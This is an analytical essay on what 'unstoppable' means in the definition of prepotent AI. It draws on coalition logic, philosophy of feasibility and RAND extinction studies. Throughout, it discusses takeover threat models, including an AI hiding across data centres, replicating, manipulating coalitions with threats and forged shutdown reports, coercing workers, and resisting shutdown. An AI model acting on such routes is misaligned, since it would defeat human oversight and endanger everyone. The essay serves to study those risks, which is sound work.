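# What counts as unstoppable in the definition of prepotent AI

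## The definition and what it leaves open

Prepotent AI is artificial intelligence whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that humans could neither stop nor reverse. Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced the term in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how to keep AI from causing human extinction. Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at MILA, an AI research institute in Montreal. They applied the existing word "prepotent", which means very powerful or predominant, to hypothetical future systems.

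Discussions of this kind usually started from "superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger wanted a lower threshold. A system that could run its own science and industry, copy itself very fast, or talk nations into ceding their resources might escape human control while remaining mediocre at much else. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said he introduced the new word so that people would not put off work on existential risk until superintelligence had arrived.

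The term therefore describes an AI's effect on the world, regardless of how the AI works internally. It is also relative, because whether an AI is prepotent depends on both what it can do and what humans could do in response. Most of the difficulty in applying the definition comes from determining what humans could do.

### The two conditions

An AI meets what we can call the impact condition if its effects on the world would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It meets the unstoppability condition if "no concurrently existing collective of humans would have the ability to reverse or stop" that impact. Critch and Krueger add that this must hold even if every member of the collective suddenly agreed to end the transformation, so an AI does not qualify merely because people disagree about whether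 to stop it. They also distinguish altering the impact from stopping it. A prepotent AI would still be prepotent if people could move its factories to another continent but could not close them.

An "AI system" here is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or share a maker. Critch remarked in the interview that all the self-driving cars in the world could count as one system. So a prepotent AI need not be a single mind with a plan or have an owner who could switch it off.

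Critch's examples show where he draws the line between stoppable and unstoppable. He imagined an AI that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply and so well that the world gives up fossil fuels and the politics of energy changes. That would be a huge transformation, but people could end it by agreeing not to answer the door. He also considered climate change stoppable, since humanity would halt it if every person agreed to. His hardest case was electricity. He thought humans probably could give it up if they all decided never to use it again, though with great difficulty.

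A common paraphrase defines prepotent AI as AI that no feasible coordinated human effort could stop. The word "feasible" is not in the original condition, and it changes the test. An effort is feasible if it is likely enough to succeed when people seriously try it under real constraints, such as rivalry and slow institutions. Critch and Krueger's condition concerns what humanity would be able to do if everyone agreed. If humanity could shut down an AI only by acting in perfect unison for a year, the paraphrase would class that AI as unstoppable, because nobody expects such unison. Under the original wording, the same AI is stoppable and therefore not prepotent.

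Readers can also make the opposite mistake. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post from October 2020, quotes the definition in full but then describes non-prepotent systems as ones "which we could decide to stop if needed". This is much more reassuring than the definition, under which an AI is not prepotent as long as some collective could stop it, even if that would take the entire human population and bring terrible losses.

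### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger placed their term between two others. The wider one is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This corresponds approximately to the impact condition, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that humans could not stop after its deployment. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound routine.

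The narrower term, unsurvivable AI, means AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. The 2020 report mostly calls it "misaligned prepotent AI". Critch said in the interview that he preferred "unsurvivable", but that some early readers had favoured the other name. He and Krueger treat every unsurvivable AI as prepotent, and set aside the case of an extinction that humans could have prevented at every step but did not.

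Prepotent AI could in principle be survivable. Critch imagined a system that builds infrastructure for everyone's health and education and that nobody can halt. But he expected almost any prepotent AI to be unsurvivable, because of what is known in the report as the human fragility argument. People need a narrow range of temperature, air pressure, radiation, oxygen, water and food, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. A large change to the Earth that nobody can correct will probably push one of those quantities out of range, unless the AI's makers have taken great care to prevent it. Critch and Krueger don't say how much care would be enough.

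The three categories also give a sequence of dates. A prepotent AI deployment event happens either when someone deploys a technology that is already prepotent or when a technology already in use becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger count both because the loss of control from that moment on may be much the same. They define transformative and unsurvivable deployment events in the same manner, and since each category lies inside the one before, the dates must come in order:

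T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(unsurvivable)

After the transformative date, a very large change will occur, though people might still stop or undo it. From the prepotent date, they can no longer stop or undo it, but they may have some power to steer it. From the unsurvivable date, they can no longer prevent human extinction. The dates may coincide, or a system may spend some time in one category before it enters the next.

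One of the report's scenarios shows how a system could become prepotent after deployment. Group A deploys a powerful AI to manage an online platform for developing machine learning. The AI is not prepotent at first because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm, which Group A's system finds and uses to acquire the missing ability. Neither group built a prepotent AI, and even an accurate safety review of Group A's system on the day of release could have missed the danger.

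### Four things the definition does not fix

Deciding whether a particular AI meets the unstoppability condition requires knowing who would try to stop it, how much they would have to sacrifice, how long they would have, and what counts as stopping it. Critch and Krueger partly answer some of these questions and leave the rest open.

Suppose an AI has spread to computers in every country and is changing the Earth on the scale that the impact condition requires. It has no power supply of its own, and people can end it only by going without electricity worldwide for a month. Each row of the table shows whether this AI is prepotent when one answer changes and the others stay at their most generous.

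| Open question | People can stop the AI if ... | People cannot stop the AI if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | everyone who runs a power grid acts together | the collective is one government, or an alliance with only some of the grids |
| At what cost? | people will bear any harm short of extinction | people will not accept mass deaths |
| Within what time? | the AI needs a year to build its own power supply | the AI needs two weeks |
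| What counts as stopping? | the AI no longer runs | the Earth must also return to its earlier state |

The machine's abilities are the same throughout, except in the row on time, where the speed of the AI's construction work sets the deadline.

The phrase "concurrently existing collective" may refer to bodies that exist at the time, such as states and alliances, or to any set of people alive at the time, organised or not. In the interview, Critch spoke of "no subset of humans", which favours the broader meaning. Under that meaning, if any group could stop the AI, then humanity as a whole, acting in agreement, could too, so the test is whether everyone together would fail. Whether a government could cope, alone or with its allies, is a different question.

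The definition does not cover what people would have to give up to stop an AI. Critch's remark about electricity suggests that difficulty alone does not make a technology unstoppable. Yet in the same passage of the interview he called dependence "a major mechanism" by which AI could become prepotent, as society grows so intertwined with a technology that stopping it becomes very hard. The two remarks are compatible only if enough dependence makes people "unable" to stop the technology, and he did not say how much would be enough.

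Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, propose a test similar to the unstoppability condition. They call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it, given its will, knowledge and resources. But they start from a notion of irreversible change that includes whatever is "extremely costly" to revoke, and they offer electricity as an example because eliminating it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Electricity is therefore practically irreversible by their test but stoppable by Critch's, because only theirs counts the suffering that reversal would cause. Nothing in either text suggests a disagreement about electricity itself or how badly people would suffer without it.

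The word "concurrently" limits the definition to people alive at the same time as the AI, but it sets no deadline for them to stop the transformation. A transformation that people could wind down over forty years is stoppable if they are allowed forty years, though much of the damage may come in the first five. The starting point is also uncertain. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to plan around is when people concerned about AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which might be years before any visible takeover. A transformation that was stoppable on the day of deployment may have become unstoppable by the time anyone notices it.

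The guidance is most explicit on what counts as stopping, but it leaves gaps. An AI counts as stoppable if people can either stop or reverse its transformative impact. Ending the AI may not end that impact. In the electricity example, the AI might be gone after a month while a chemical process it had started in the atmosphere continued. Slowing is another doubtful case. If people can hold a transformation to a tenth of its speed for as long as they like, then by the letter of the definition they have altered it without stopping it, though the result might look much like success for several generations. The definition also doesn't specify how long the AI must stay stopped. Somebody may have kept a copy on a disk and may start it again when the power returns.

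### Why forecasts can differ without disagreement

Two forecasters with the same expectations about technology could date prepotent AI ten years apart. Suppose both expect an AI like the one in the table, which only a month without electricity could stop, to exist in 2035, and one with its own power supply, which the blackout could not stop, to exist by 2045. The first forecaster allows any harm short of extinction and dates prepotent AI to 2045. The second excludes remedies that would kill millions, such as the blackout, and dates it to 2035. No evidence about chips or algorithms could close this gap, because it comes entirely from how much harm each assumes people would accept to stop the AI.

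Published forecasts have a milder form of this problem. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that people use terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI" differently, which makes their dates hard to compare. His own threshold is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The takeover half of that threshold resembles the unstoppability condition and leaves the same questions open, namely whose resistance the AI would have to overcome and how much warning they would have had. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objected that they did not know how to operationalise the point at which AI "could take over from humanity", and suspected that people would disagree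 for years about whether the world had reached it.

Ord defends vague thresholds on the grounds that they work well from a distance. Hikers who plan a climb into the clouds can sensibly pack ropes for the fog, even though they will never agree on the exact step at which they entered it. This is a fair reply to a complaint about blurred edges, but it helps less with prepotence. Hikers can see the fog thicken, whereas a united human attempt to stop a given AI may never take place, so observation alone may not settle, even afterwards, whether it could have succeeded. The two forecasters above also have different thresholds in mind, which is a separate problem from vagueness.

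The looseness of the definition did limited harm to Critch and Krueger's purpose. They were asking researchers to think about how to avoid building such systems, and that work can begin without an exact boundary. The four questions also hardly matter in some cases. The solar-panel seller is stoppable under almost any reasonable answers to them, and a machine that covered the planet with copies of itself in an afternoon would be unstoppable under all of them. The answers matter more for systems in between, which people depend on heavily and could remove only slowly, by acting together and at great expense.

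## If everyone agreed, could they stop it?

To apply the unstoppability condition as Critch and Krueger wrote it, we imagine that everyone alive wants the transformation to end, then work out whether they could end it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that if everyone in the world wanted a prepotent technology to stop, "we would fail". Nobody expects such agreement, but there are good reasons to assume it.

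### The case for granting agreement

Two AI systems could both be changing the Earth for the worse, and the damage may be equally bad. One keeps running because two rival governments profit from it and neither will switch it off alone. The other has factories that can repel any attack. A treaty would end the first AI but not the second, so only the second counts as prepotent. Assuming that everyone agrees to stop an AI separates harm that comes from the technology's powers from harm that comes from people's failure to cooperate.

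Elsewhere, Critch and Krueger also distinguish between having an ability and using it. They call an AI "extinctive" but not unsurvivable if it leads to an extinction that people could have prevented at every step, because people had the ability to survive and failed to use it. They also treat races between developers, economic displacement and human enfeeblement as social conditions that make a disastrous deployment more likely. If political failure were part of what makes an AI prepotent, the definition of the effect would already include some of its causes.

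Whether an AI counts as prepotent also doesn't change when a treaty lapses or a government falls, so an engineer can assess this without forecasting elections. An AI qualifies only if eight billion people working together couldn't stop it, which makes the label informative. If an AI does qualify, no diplomacy after deployment will help, and all the useful work has to happen before then.

Critch and Krueger fix everyone's preferences on purpose, because they want to know what remains impossible once preferences are no obstacle. *Reasoning about cooperation, actions and preferences*, a paper on the logic of group ability, argues that a theory of what groups can achieve should include their plans and preferences. That is right if the aim is to predict what a group will do. Critch and Krueger have a different aim, so they can leave out preferences, but leaving out plans is harder.

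### Why the test comes down to all of humanity

Marc Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) gives us a way to state the condition exactly. Pauly introduced Coalition Logic, a formal language for what groups can bring about by acting together. Take a finite set of agents, N. A coalition C is any subset of N. All the agents choose their actions at once, and the combined choice fixes the outcome. A coalition can force a set of outcomes X if it can guarantee that the result lies in X. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) spells out what a guarantee requires, namely a joint strategy that works whatever strategies the other players adopt:

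C can force X ⇔ there is a joint plan s for C such that, for every choice t by the agents outside C, outcome(s, t) is in X

Pauly writes this as [C]φ, where φ is a statement that holds in exactly the outcomes in X. *Beyond Ability* (2026) uses ⟨C⟩φ, read as "coalition C can ensure φ". In our case, N contains H, the set of all living people, and the automated units that make up the AI. X contains every outcome in which people have stopped or reversed the transformation. An AI is unstoppable if no coalition within H can force X.

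This looks like an enormous number of separate tests, one for every possible group of people, but they collapse into one. Suppose the staff of the world's power grids have a plan that ends the transformation whatever anybody else does. Now let the world's bakers join them. The grid staff carry out the same plan, and the bakers do anything they like. The bakers were already among the people whose choices could not spoil the plan, so it still works. We can go on adding people in this way until the coalition is the whole of humanity. Adding members therefore never reduces a coalition's power, and it follows that:

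no coalition within H can stop the AI ⇔ H cannot stop the AI

Support from humans who side with the AI does not count toward making it unstoppable, because those humans belong to H and the definition assumes that they have changed their minds.

The proof needs two assumptions about how actions combine, which *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) calls seriality and independence of agents. Seriality means that every coalition always has some joint action available. Independence means that two separate coalitions can always carry out their chosen actions together. Real crowds can violate independence. For example, if a control room has space for only six people and six newcomers insist on going in, the operators cannot work. If everyone agrees, most such cases do not arise, because newcomers who want the plan to succeed can stay at home. *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate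 Logic* (2017) reports that a theorem in Pauly's paper is "not in fact entirely correct", but the proof does not use that theorem.

Translating the English into Pauly's logic loses two things, one of which is the difference between a guarantee and a chance. Suppose the AI can hide in either of two bunkers and humanity can destroy only one before the AI escapes. No plan guarantees success, so humanity cannot force the AI to stop, yet it has an even chance of stopping it. It would be odd to say here that "we would fail". Pauly's logic gives a clear answer when success is certain or impossible, but it is too strict in between.

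The other concerns the AI's own choices. "Whatever anybody else does" includes whatever the AI does, which matters if the AI could resist a shutdown but was built to accept one. Humanity cannot force such an AI to stop if we model it as a player free to use all its powers, but people can stop it by asking if we model it as a mechanism with fixed responses. The mechanism seems the better model, because Critch and Krueger tried not to rely on treating AI systems as agents, and their condition concerns what would happen if people deployed a particular system. On that model, an obedient AI is not prepotent, however powerful it is. But a plan that relies on obedience is only as reliable as people's knowledge of the mechanism, which Coalition Logic does not represent.

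### A plan that exists and a plan that people know

A group of people stands in front of a safe whose combination nobody knows. Some sequence of numbers opens it, and any of them could dial that sequence. By Pauly's definition they can force the safe open. In the ordinary sense they can't, at least not today. The difference is in the order of two phrases:

- *A plan exists:* for every possible combination, there is a plan that opens the safe.
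- *The group knows a plan:* there is one plan that opens the safe for every combination the group cannot rule out.

Much of the standard theory sets this difference aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* explicitly leaves out the role of knowledge in strategic decisions. Alternating-time temporal logic, which computer scientists use to describe what groups can achieve over many moves, at least allows for plans such as "keep trying combinations until it opens". Coalition Logic is essentially the part of it that deals with a single move. For longer plans, *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly, 2001) distinguishes what a group can achieve eventually from what it can maintain throughout. This matters for AI because people may be able to switch an AI off eventually but be unable to keep it off.

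People can also lack the knowledge they need when several plans would work but they have not settled on the same one. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* studies information and joint ability when two players have to coordinate tacitly. Suppose that two crews can each cut a northern or a southern power line, and the AI goes down only if both cut the same one. Both crews want the AI gone, but if they cannot talk, they may choose different lines. Critch and Krueger's clause assumes people agree that they should stop the transformation, but not that they have chosen a plan or know one that works.

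Whether an AI counts as stoppable has to depend partly on what people know. Some sequence of keystrokes could probably crash or take control of nearly any piece of software. If the mere existence of such a sequence made an AI stoppable, hardly any AI would be prepotent, even among those that humanity had no hope of defeating. The original reading is therefore more sensible if stopping an AI requires a plan that people know, or could discover in time by pooling what they know. The all-of-humanity result still holds, because a larger group that shares everything knows at least as much as a smaller one within it. If everyone agreed, the group would also include the AI's developers, the engineers who run its servers and anybody who has been hiding a copy.

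Ignorance does not always make people unable to act. If the combination of the safe is three numbers from 0 to 99, there are a million possibilities, and a group that tries them all at ten seconds each will open it within four months. But if the lock jams permanently after three wrong attempts, the group has no plan that is sure to work, so not knowing the combination makes them unable to open the safe rather than just slow to do it.

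The same arithmetic applies to an AI that runs in only 10 of the world's 1,000 data centres (both numbers are invented). If the operators know which ten, they can stop the AI by closing them. Otherwise, the only plan certain to work is to close all 1,000. If they close 500 at random, the chance of including all ten is below one in a thousand. With 900 it is about 35%, and even with 990 there is still roughly a one in ten chance that a copy survives. The operators must also act together. If the AI can move, and they reopen each building after a clean inspection, it could keep moving into reopened buildings indefinitely.

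Under the original reading, this AI is stoppable in both cases because the operators could together close everything. Without a good map, they would have to make 990 unnecessary closures. How many closures people would accept is a separate question. Not knowing where the AI is would make it impossible to stop if no list covered all the places it might be, for example if there were copies on private disks or in a building that nobody has heard of.

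Some evidence suggests that specialists see a lack of knowledge about the AI as a bottleneck. *Infinite Potential*, from the American think tank RAND, summarises a crisis exercise RAND ran about a cyberattack that a rogue AI agent might have caused. Many participants thought that if an AI agent was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agent had spread across so many systems. They prioritised more resilient infrastructure, a detailed response plan drawn up before the crisis, and rapid analysis of AI and cyber activity, which would help responders locate the AI. The participants were judging what the United States could do. All of humanity acting in agreement could do far more, but it would still need to find the AI.

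Critch and Krueger point out that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner and are hard to shut down by legitimate means. If everyone agreed, however, it would no longer matter who owns the machines, because nobody's permission would be missing.

### Machines that need people

If everyone agreed to stop an AI that depends on human labour, they could do so by refusing to do that work. The most capable systems depend on a great deal of it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes the supply chain: expensive chips, mostly from a single provider; a dominant manufacturer that makes them; other companies that build the equipment for its factories; and large data centres that need substantial power and cooling. People do much of the work at every stage. Refusing to do it requires no weapons or special insight, and everyone already knows how. So an AI that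 must keep running to keep transforming the Earth cannot be prepotent until it can power, repair and replace its own hardware without human help.

The RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon reached a similar requirement by a different method in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things the AI would need: extinction as an objective, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without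 human support.

The last requirement matters most for pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to find and kill them after most of its maintainers had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND study's judgement that by then the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would face the same problem if its maintainers were alive but refused to work. The study is based on reasoning about scenarios, not experiments, and extinction is a narrower subject than prepotence, but the AI's dependence on maintainers is the same in both cases.

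Damage that outlasts the machine is an exception. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. If an AI tricked human-run factories into releasing them, the heating would continue even if the AI lost its power supply the next day. Vermeer says that any extinction project would fail without all four abilities. But he requires independence from humans because the AI would have to take further action after society collapsed, and gases already in the air would require little further action. The Sociable's summary does not include survival without maintainers among the minimum requirements for this route. More exactly, then, a prepotent AI must either be able to do without human upkeep or cause changes that people cannot undo after it has stopped.

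An AI might also force people to maintain it. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, replies to Vermeer that loss of control is the decisive step. Once an AI rules, it could order some people to make weapons or to kill others, and it would have billions of years to cause extinction. This is a serious objection to taking comfort from the RAND study. It is weaker against the argument from upkeep, because a threat works only on a person who would rather comply, and the definition assumes that everyone has agreed to end the AI's rule. But an AI that held power over frightened workers for ten years could have them build the robots that replace them, and refusing to work would then no longer stop it.

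This kind of dependence can shrink gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) says it is neither binary nor permanent, and describes a hypothetical machine-run industry on Mars that relies on supplies from Earth at first and gradually makes more of them itself. The paper argues that the raw materials are available and that the hard parts are robotics, reliable manufacturing and precision supply chains. These are very hard problems, and showing that such an industry is conceivable does little to establish when it will exist. Such a colony also would not be prepotent if it left the Earth alone, because the impact condition concerns humanity's habitat.

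If capable AI came to need far less computing power, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* expects its physical dependence to fall towards that of earlier digital technologies. Even a program that runs on ordinary laptops would still need people to keep them charged. Stopping it would require more people to refuse, perhaps nearly everyone, but the original reading assumes that everyone would. Escaping a developer's control doesn't end the dependence either. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) discusses recent episodes in which AI systems reportedly escaped their developers' control and went on hacking sprees. The columnist argues that the humans responsible had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. Even if the more alarming interpretation is right, hacking doesn't give a system its own power stations or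 chip factories.

People may also come to depend on AI, which could weaken their ability to stop it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this mathematically. In normal times, people who can manage without AI have fewer offspring (1 − c_H each) than people who rely on it (1 each). The penalty that humans can impose on the replication of disobedient AI is proportional to the average independence they have kept. Even if people can tell obedient AI from self-directed AI perfectly, obedient AI grows faster only when that average exceeds c/π_max, where π_max is the penalty that fully independent humans could impose and c can be understood as the handicap of obedience. If c is 0.1 and π_max is 0.5, humans need to have kept more than a fifth of their independence. Natural selection among humans may not preserve that much, though it can if new generations of AI follow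 one another often enough.

The model describes inheritance over generations, so it gives no guidance about the next decade, but it helps show which remedies people would lose first. They would lose the ability to single out disobedient systems before the ability to switch off everything, because the first requires the skill to judge AI behaviour without AI's help and the second requires hardly any skill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it while lacking any workable alternative. Under the original reading, that organisation can still stop the system, but no longer without disruption.

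### The three example capabilities

Critch and Krueger list technological autonomy, replication speed and social acumen as capabilities that might make an AI prepotent. If everyone agreed to stop the AI, some of these capabilities would do less than others to make it unstoppable.

A technologically autonomous AI outperforms the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. The report compares humans facing such a system to animals facing human industry. The comparison fits the definition well, because animals could not stop a motorway even if they all agreed to oppose it. But the AI is unstoppable because of its industry. Even a brilliant system would stop if it worked only through human-run laboratories and the staff quit working. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch describes small factories that do their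 own mining, develop new materials and build more factories, which is much closer to what the condition requires. He adds that the AI might have nuclear weapons aimed at us, "so we can't" stop it. However, Vermeer's team judged that even the world's entire stock of more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. If enough people could carry on the attack after a nuclear strike, the weapons would make stopping the AI catastrophic but not impossible.

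Replication speed passes this test more easily, because people might have no time to act even if they all agreed. An AI with this capability could copy itself and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene, as a virus can overwhelm an animal's immune system without being intelligent. Suppose a one-gram machine can build a copy of itself from ordinary soil every day, and each copy does the same. After thirty days there would be about a thousand tonnes of machines, which people might still destroy if they knew where to look. After sixty days there would be more than a trillion tonnes. These machines get what they need from the soil, whereas a computer program that copied itself as fast would depend on hardware that people own and power, so they could stop it by switching all the hardware off. Critch thought physical replicators less plausible than autonomous factories,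 though he had no strong view.

Social acumen, the capability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually, is the difficult case. Critch and Krueger illustrate it with the Holocaust, which they say one man's highly influential words did much to bring about. But that man's power depended on other people's obedience. If every soldier, official and railwayman had refused, the killing would have stopped, so it was stoppable by their own condition. The analogy shows how much harm persuasion can do when people don't agree, a possibility the definition excludes by assuming that everyone does.

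Critch's version in the interview has the same problem. He imagines an AI that wins public office and brokers deals between nations. Whenever people try to organise against it, it whispers, threatens and makes offers until the group breaks up, "even though everybody wants it to stop". Threats and offers work by changing what a person is willing to do, and somebody who takes the bribe has left the agreement. So if we assume the agreement lasts long enough to act on, the AI loses most of this power. But agreement doesn't protect people from lies about the facts. They can be unanimous in wanting the AI gone and still believe a forged report that it has already shut down, or close the wrong ten data centres. They could protect themselves with a plan so simple that it needs no further messages, such as switching off every machine within reach and leaving it off.

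The example still works because of the part about resources. If nations have already handed over their power stations, factories and weapons, people who change their minds may no longer control anything that matters. But the handover has to be physical, because a contract that gives an AI legal title to a power station has no effect once the whole crew ignores it. The station has to run without a crew and keep out anyone who comes to shut it down. So an AI could become prepotent through persuasion, but it would need autonomous machinery to remain so.

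## What would real institutions manage to do?

On a second reading of the unstoppability condition, which we can call the feasibility reading, an AI is unstoppable if no effort that real people and institutions could mount would be likely to succeed. The original reading assumes that everyone already agrees to stop the AI. But if a company releases a powerful AI and something goes wrong, it can count on help from, at most, governments that distrust one another, regulators with limited staff, and rival firms that answer to shareholders.

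Any AI that is unstoppable on the original reading is also unstoppable on the feasibility reading, because humanity can't do more when divided than when united. An AI that people could stop if they all acted together, but in practice would not manage to stop, is unstoppable only on the feasibility reading.

### Why decisions depend on actual prospects

Suppose an AI runs in data centres in ten countries, all ten governments must act to shut it down, and a joint shutdown would work 95% of the time. On the original reading, this AI is stoppable. Now suppose each government would join with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten join is about 11%, and the chance that they join and succeed is about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could release an AI on the grounds that humanity could stop it, even though an attempt to stop it would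 fail about nine times in ten.

Philosophers have debated a smaller version of this question. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, discusses Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's case of a professor who has a duty to agree to review a book and then write the review. If he accepts, he will put it off and never write it. If he declines, somebody else can review the book. Many philosophers think he should therefore decline, even though the best thing he could do is accept and write the review.

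*The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (Lawford-Smith 2012) gives a reason to disagree. Accepting and writing the review is still one of the professor's options, even though he won't write it. But this doesn't help the company, which can choose to release the AI but can't choose what ten governments do afterwards.

### More than possible, but not the same as likely

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, try to work out what "can" means in the principle that people ought to do something only if they can. It must mean more than that the action is possible. Someone with no medical training might happen to make all the right cuts in a brain operation without breaking any law of nature, but the operation isn't feasible for him. Nor does "can" mean "probably will". A father is so lazy that on Saturday he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper and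 miss his daughter's hockey game. Going to the game is still perfectly feasible for him. Brennan and Southwood conclude that feasibility depends on the chance of success given an attempt:

X is feasible for A ⇔ P(A succeeds in doing X | A tries to do X) is reasonably high

Unlike the untrained surgeon, the father would succeed if he tried. A government that could close the only data centre running a dangerous model, but prefers to keep the tax revenue, is in the father's position. That AI is stoppable even on the feasibility reading, because a serious attempt to stop it would work.

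Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, begin from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Some limits on what we can bring about are hard, meaning that they rule an outcome out, and others are soft, meaning that they only make it less likely. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns this distinction into two tests for an outcome O:

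- *Whether O is feasible at all:* some agent has an action A for which P(O | A) > 0.
- *How feasible O is:* P(O | the best action that any agent has).

Hard constraints include the laws of logic and nature, and also temporary shortages, such as the absolute limit of a budget or workforce. If an AI will finish building its own power supply in six months and training enough inspectors takes at least a year, the shortage of inspectors is a hard constraint on any plan that needs them. Economic systems, entrenched institutions and culture are soft constraints. Lawford-Smith thinks the yes-or-no test is of little use in politics, since few serious proposals have no chance at all. It would be of little use here too, because almost any AI would count as stoppable if a one-in-a-million chance were enough. The feasibility reading needs a cut-off above zero, and "reasonably high" doesn't give a number.

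In her account, when we ask what is feasible for an agent, we assume that the agent tries, but we take everyone else's motives as they are. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift North Korea's restrictions on leaving the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim. In the example of the ten countries, a government that has decided to act still needs the other nine, so its chance of success is 0.8⁹ × 0.95, or about 13%. But its best action may be to persuade the others first. If sharing evidence and offering compensation would raise each one's probability of joining to 95%, the chance of success becomes about 60%. So even the feasibility reading allows for politics to change, and whatever real diplomats could achieve in the time available counts towards stopping the AI.

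If we assume that institutions try to stop an AI, we overlook obstacles that prevent them from trying. A regulator might easily succeed if it tried to shut down an AI, but never try because the AI's activity looks like ordinary trade. On the simple conditional account, which considers only the chance of success given an attempt, this AI is stoppable. That seems wrong if nobody could discover the danger. It makes more sense to imagine institutions starting from what they know or could find out in time. Zofia Stemplowska's *Feasibility* (2016) also moves away from the simple conditional account, arguing that some things we ask of groups look feasible but are not.

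### Groups that cannot act as one

Suppose a vineyard's grapes will go bad unless somebody picks them soon. If a fruit-pickers' union is free nearby, picking them is feasible, because the union can make decisions and coordinate its members. Lawford-Smith does not count an uncoordinated crowd of the same size as an agent, so the crowd has no options as a group. Humanity is much more like the crowd, because it has no procedure for deciding what all its members will do. On her account, we therefore can't ask what is feasible for humanity, only what existing agents such as governments, alliances and companies could each bring about.

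This leads her to a different verdict on climate change from Critch, who considered it stoppable. Lawford-Smith says global carbon neutrality is possible but declines to call it feasible, because it depends on many countries acting together and she doesn't want to ignore how hard that is. The two could reach these different verdicts even if they agreed on every fact about emissions and climate diplomacy.

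Brennan and Southwood observe that people often say "we ought to" do something when they have specific other people in mind. They insist that the "we" with the duty must be the same "we" for whom the action is feasible. Saying "we can always switch it off" makes it easy to confuse the two groups. Humanity as a whole may be able to switch an AI off even if the people who are supposed to do it, one country's regulators, cannot.

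Even an organised group may lack an ability that outsiders assume it has. Lawford-Smith argues that what a group can do depends on what its members can do, and gives the example of the German military under Hitler. It had weapons, training and access to him. But informers were everywhere, the likely penalty for treason was death, and soldiers had sworn personal oaths to Hitler. Anyone planning a coup would have had to trust somebody else, so she concludes that the military probably could not have overthrown him. On the original reading it could have, because if all the soldiers had agreed, there would have been no informers to fear.

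Her conclusion is a little too strong. German officers plotted against Hitler, and in July 1944 one of them set off a bomb at his headquarters. The coup failed within a day. This suggests that, under her own graded test, the officers had a small chance of success rather than no ability to succeed. An AI that could read most private messages might put its opponents in a similar position, even if nearly all of them wanted it gone.

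### Estlund's reply

Estlund warns against inferring that people can't do something from the fact that they won't. On his account, a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. Drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack is possible, but nobody has the ability to do it, because persistence doesn't improve the odds of a single draw. A man who never helps his neighbour because he cares too little is still able to help her. Estlund extends this to people who cannot bring themselves to act, and defends that extension against the philosopher David Wiens in *Reply to Wiens* (2015).

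This supports the original reading as an interpretation of the text, because Critch and Krueger wrote about whether people would have "the ability" to stop or reverse the transformation. If humanity would succeed by trying and not giving up, it has that ability even if we forecast that it will never try. But unlike the neighbour, who can try by himself, eight billion people have to find out that the others are trying too, and arranging this is a large part of the task.

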